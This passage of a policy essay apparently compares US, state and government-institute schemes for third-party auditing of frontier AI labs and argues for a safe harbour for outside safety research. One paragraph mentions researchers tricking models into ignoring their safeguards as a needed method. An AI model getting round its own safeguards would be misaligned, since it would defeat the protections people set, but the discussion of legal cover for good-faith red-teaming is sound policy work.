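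| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The lab | The lab | Records, staff and systems, subject to security rules | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and pay doesn't depend on results |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The lab, from a licensed list | Presumably the lab | Records, staff and systems, subject to narrower security rules | Proof of independence from the AI industry, with details left to regulation |
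| White House accord | Left open | Left open | None | Left open |

#### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would keep more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

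Unless Congress passes the bill before the new session begins on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). One of their new House leaders, Ted Lieu, is drafting his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At the December event that Keith covered, neither Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

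### What government institutes solve

A government institute such as Britain's AI Security Institute needs no money from labs, and a lab can't dismiss it or hire a rival in its place, so labs lose most of their power to choose their evaluator. Its staff can hold security clearances, which makes it easier to share secrets with them. But public funding doesn't give an institute access, and if it needs a lab's consent, it has the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with the companies.

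Governments also have their own interests. They want AI companies to invest in their country, they buy AI for their own departments, and they may not want to publish a fault in a national champion while a foreign competitor is catching up. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its tasks now include guarding against foreign regulation that the government considers a burden on American technology. That is a legitimate aim for a government, but it gives CAISI a reason to avoid findings about American models that foreign regulators could use.

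Funding can also depend on politics. A bill that Obernolte and other House Republicans hoped to pass before January would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). A fixed sum for three years would protect the centre better than a yearly negotiation, but its managers would still know that funding after 2029 depends on Congress.

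A legal right of access would solve the first problem, and separation from ministers would reduce the second. A government evaluator could be modeled on central banks and national audit offices, whose heads serve fixed terms and may publish without a minister's approval. Governments can also let private evaluators run similar tests. A lab and a government may both want to hide the same fault, but an independent charity with its own access is less likely to want to hide it.

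### Research without an invitation

Outsiders can test a released model without any partnership if the lab can't punish them for it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that, as of February 2025, none of seven leading developers had policies that fully protected outside research. Their terms of service generally prohibited methods that safety researchers need, such as tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. A researcher who used these methods could lose their account or face legal action, even if they privately reported any weakness they found.

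The brief proposes a safe harbour, which is a promise or a law that protects research done in good faith. To be useful, it has to protect against both lawsuits and account suspensions, because a ban can stop a project as effectively as a court order. In return, researchers have to follow rules, such as leaving other users' data alone and giving the company time to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing it. Many companies and the US Justice Department's policy on prosecutions already give similar protection to researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for the same protection for AI research.

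A safe harbour takes away the lab's power to choose its evaluators and to end their work, at least for public models. Evaluators don't need to apply, and a critical result doesn't put their next test at risk. A safe harbour also allows a version of Gujarat's repeat checks. If an invited evaluator reports before release that a model's safeguards are strong, any qualified team can try to break them the day after release, so the invited evaluator has a reason to be accurate.

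These checks come too late to affect the release, and they can't cover internal models, versions without safeguards or company records. A company can also have good reason to suspend an account that someone seems to be using to build a weapon, since its automated systems can't always tell a researcher from a criminal. Registering researchers in advance would help, provided someone other than the lab decides who may register.

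### Expertise, secrets, cost and paperwork

There may be too few qualified evaluators for mandatory testing. METR already has trouble hiring, and if a law requires every lab to find an auditor, firms that know little about AI could fill the gap. Illinois is giving the market time to grow by starting its audits in 2028. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract to specialists, and would require a yearly report to Congress on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent. Guaranteed work at a fair price may also attract people. In Gujarat, more auditors applied to join the reformed system than it could take, though those auditors were already trained. The EU code's exception for labs that can't find an evaluator is riskier, because the lab itself does the searching.

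Labs also fear that an evaluator they did not choose could leak their secrets. Under the American bill, a lab could require auditors to read sensitive records on its premises and could restrict their copying and note-taking. These are reasonable precautions if the auditor can still take away enough evidence to support its conclusions. Assignment might help with security, since one public body could vet evaluators for all the labs. But a leak from an evaluator that had worked at several labs would do more damage.

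Cost is the weakest of these objections for the largest companies. Gujarat's reform nearly doubled the price of an audit, but only because the old price was too low to pay for a real one. A lab that meets the bill's spending threshold for a licensed verifier spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI. An evaluation programme that cost $20 million a year would add about 0.6% to that. The same sum could ruin a start-up, which is why the laws apply only above certain thresholds.

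Audits can also become a formality, as they had in Gujarat. Auditors there sold reports for less than the cost of the measurements, and the regulator barely read them because it assumed they were wrong. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not act on them. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said at the event Keith covered that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. He represents companies that the audits would burden, but he is right that an auditor without a standard can only check whether the documents exist.

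Illinois is vulnerable to this problem because its auditors check compliance more than danger. Each lab writes its own safety framework, so a lab that promised little could pass every year. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, and to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of catastrophe. The secretary could then suspend the model. The verifiers' reports would therefore have consequences, as auditors' reports did in Gujarat, where the dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down.
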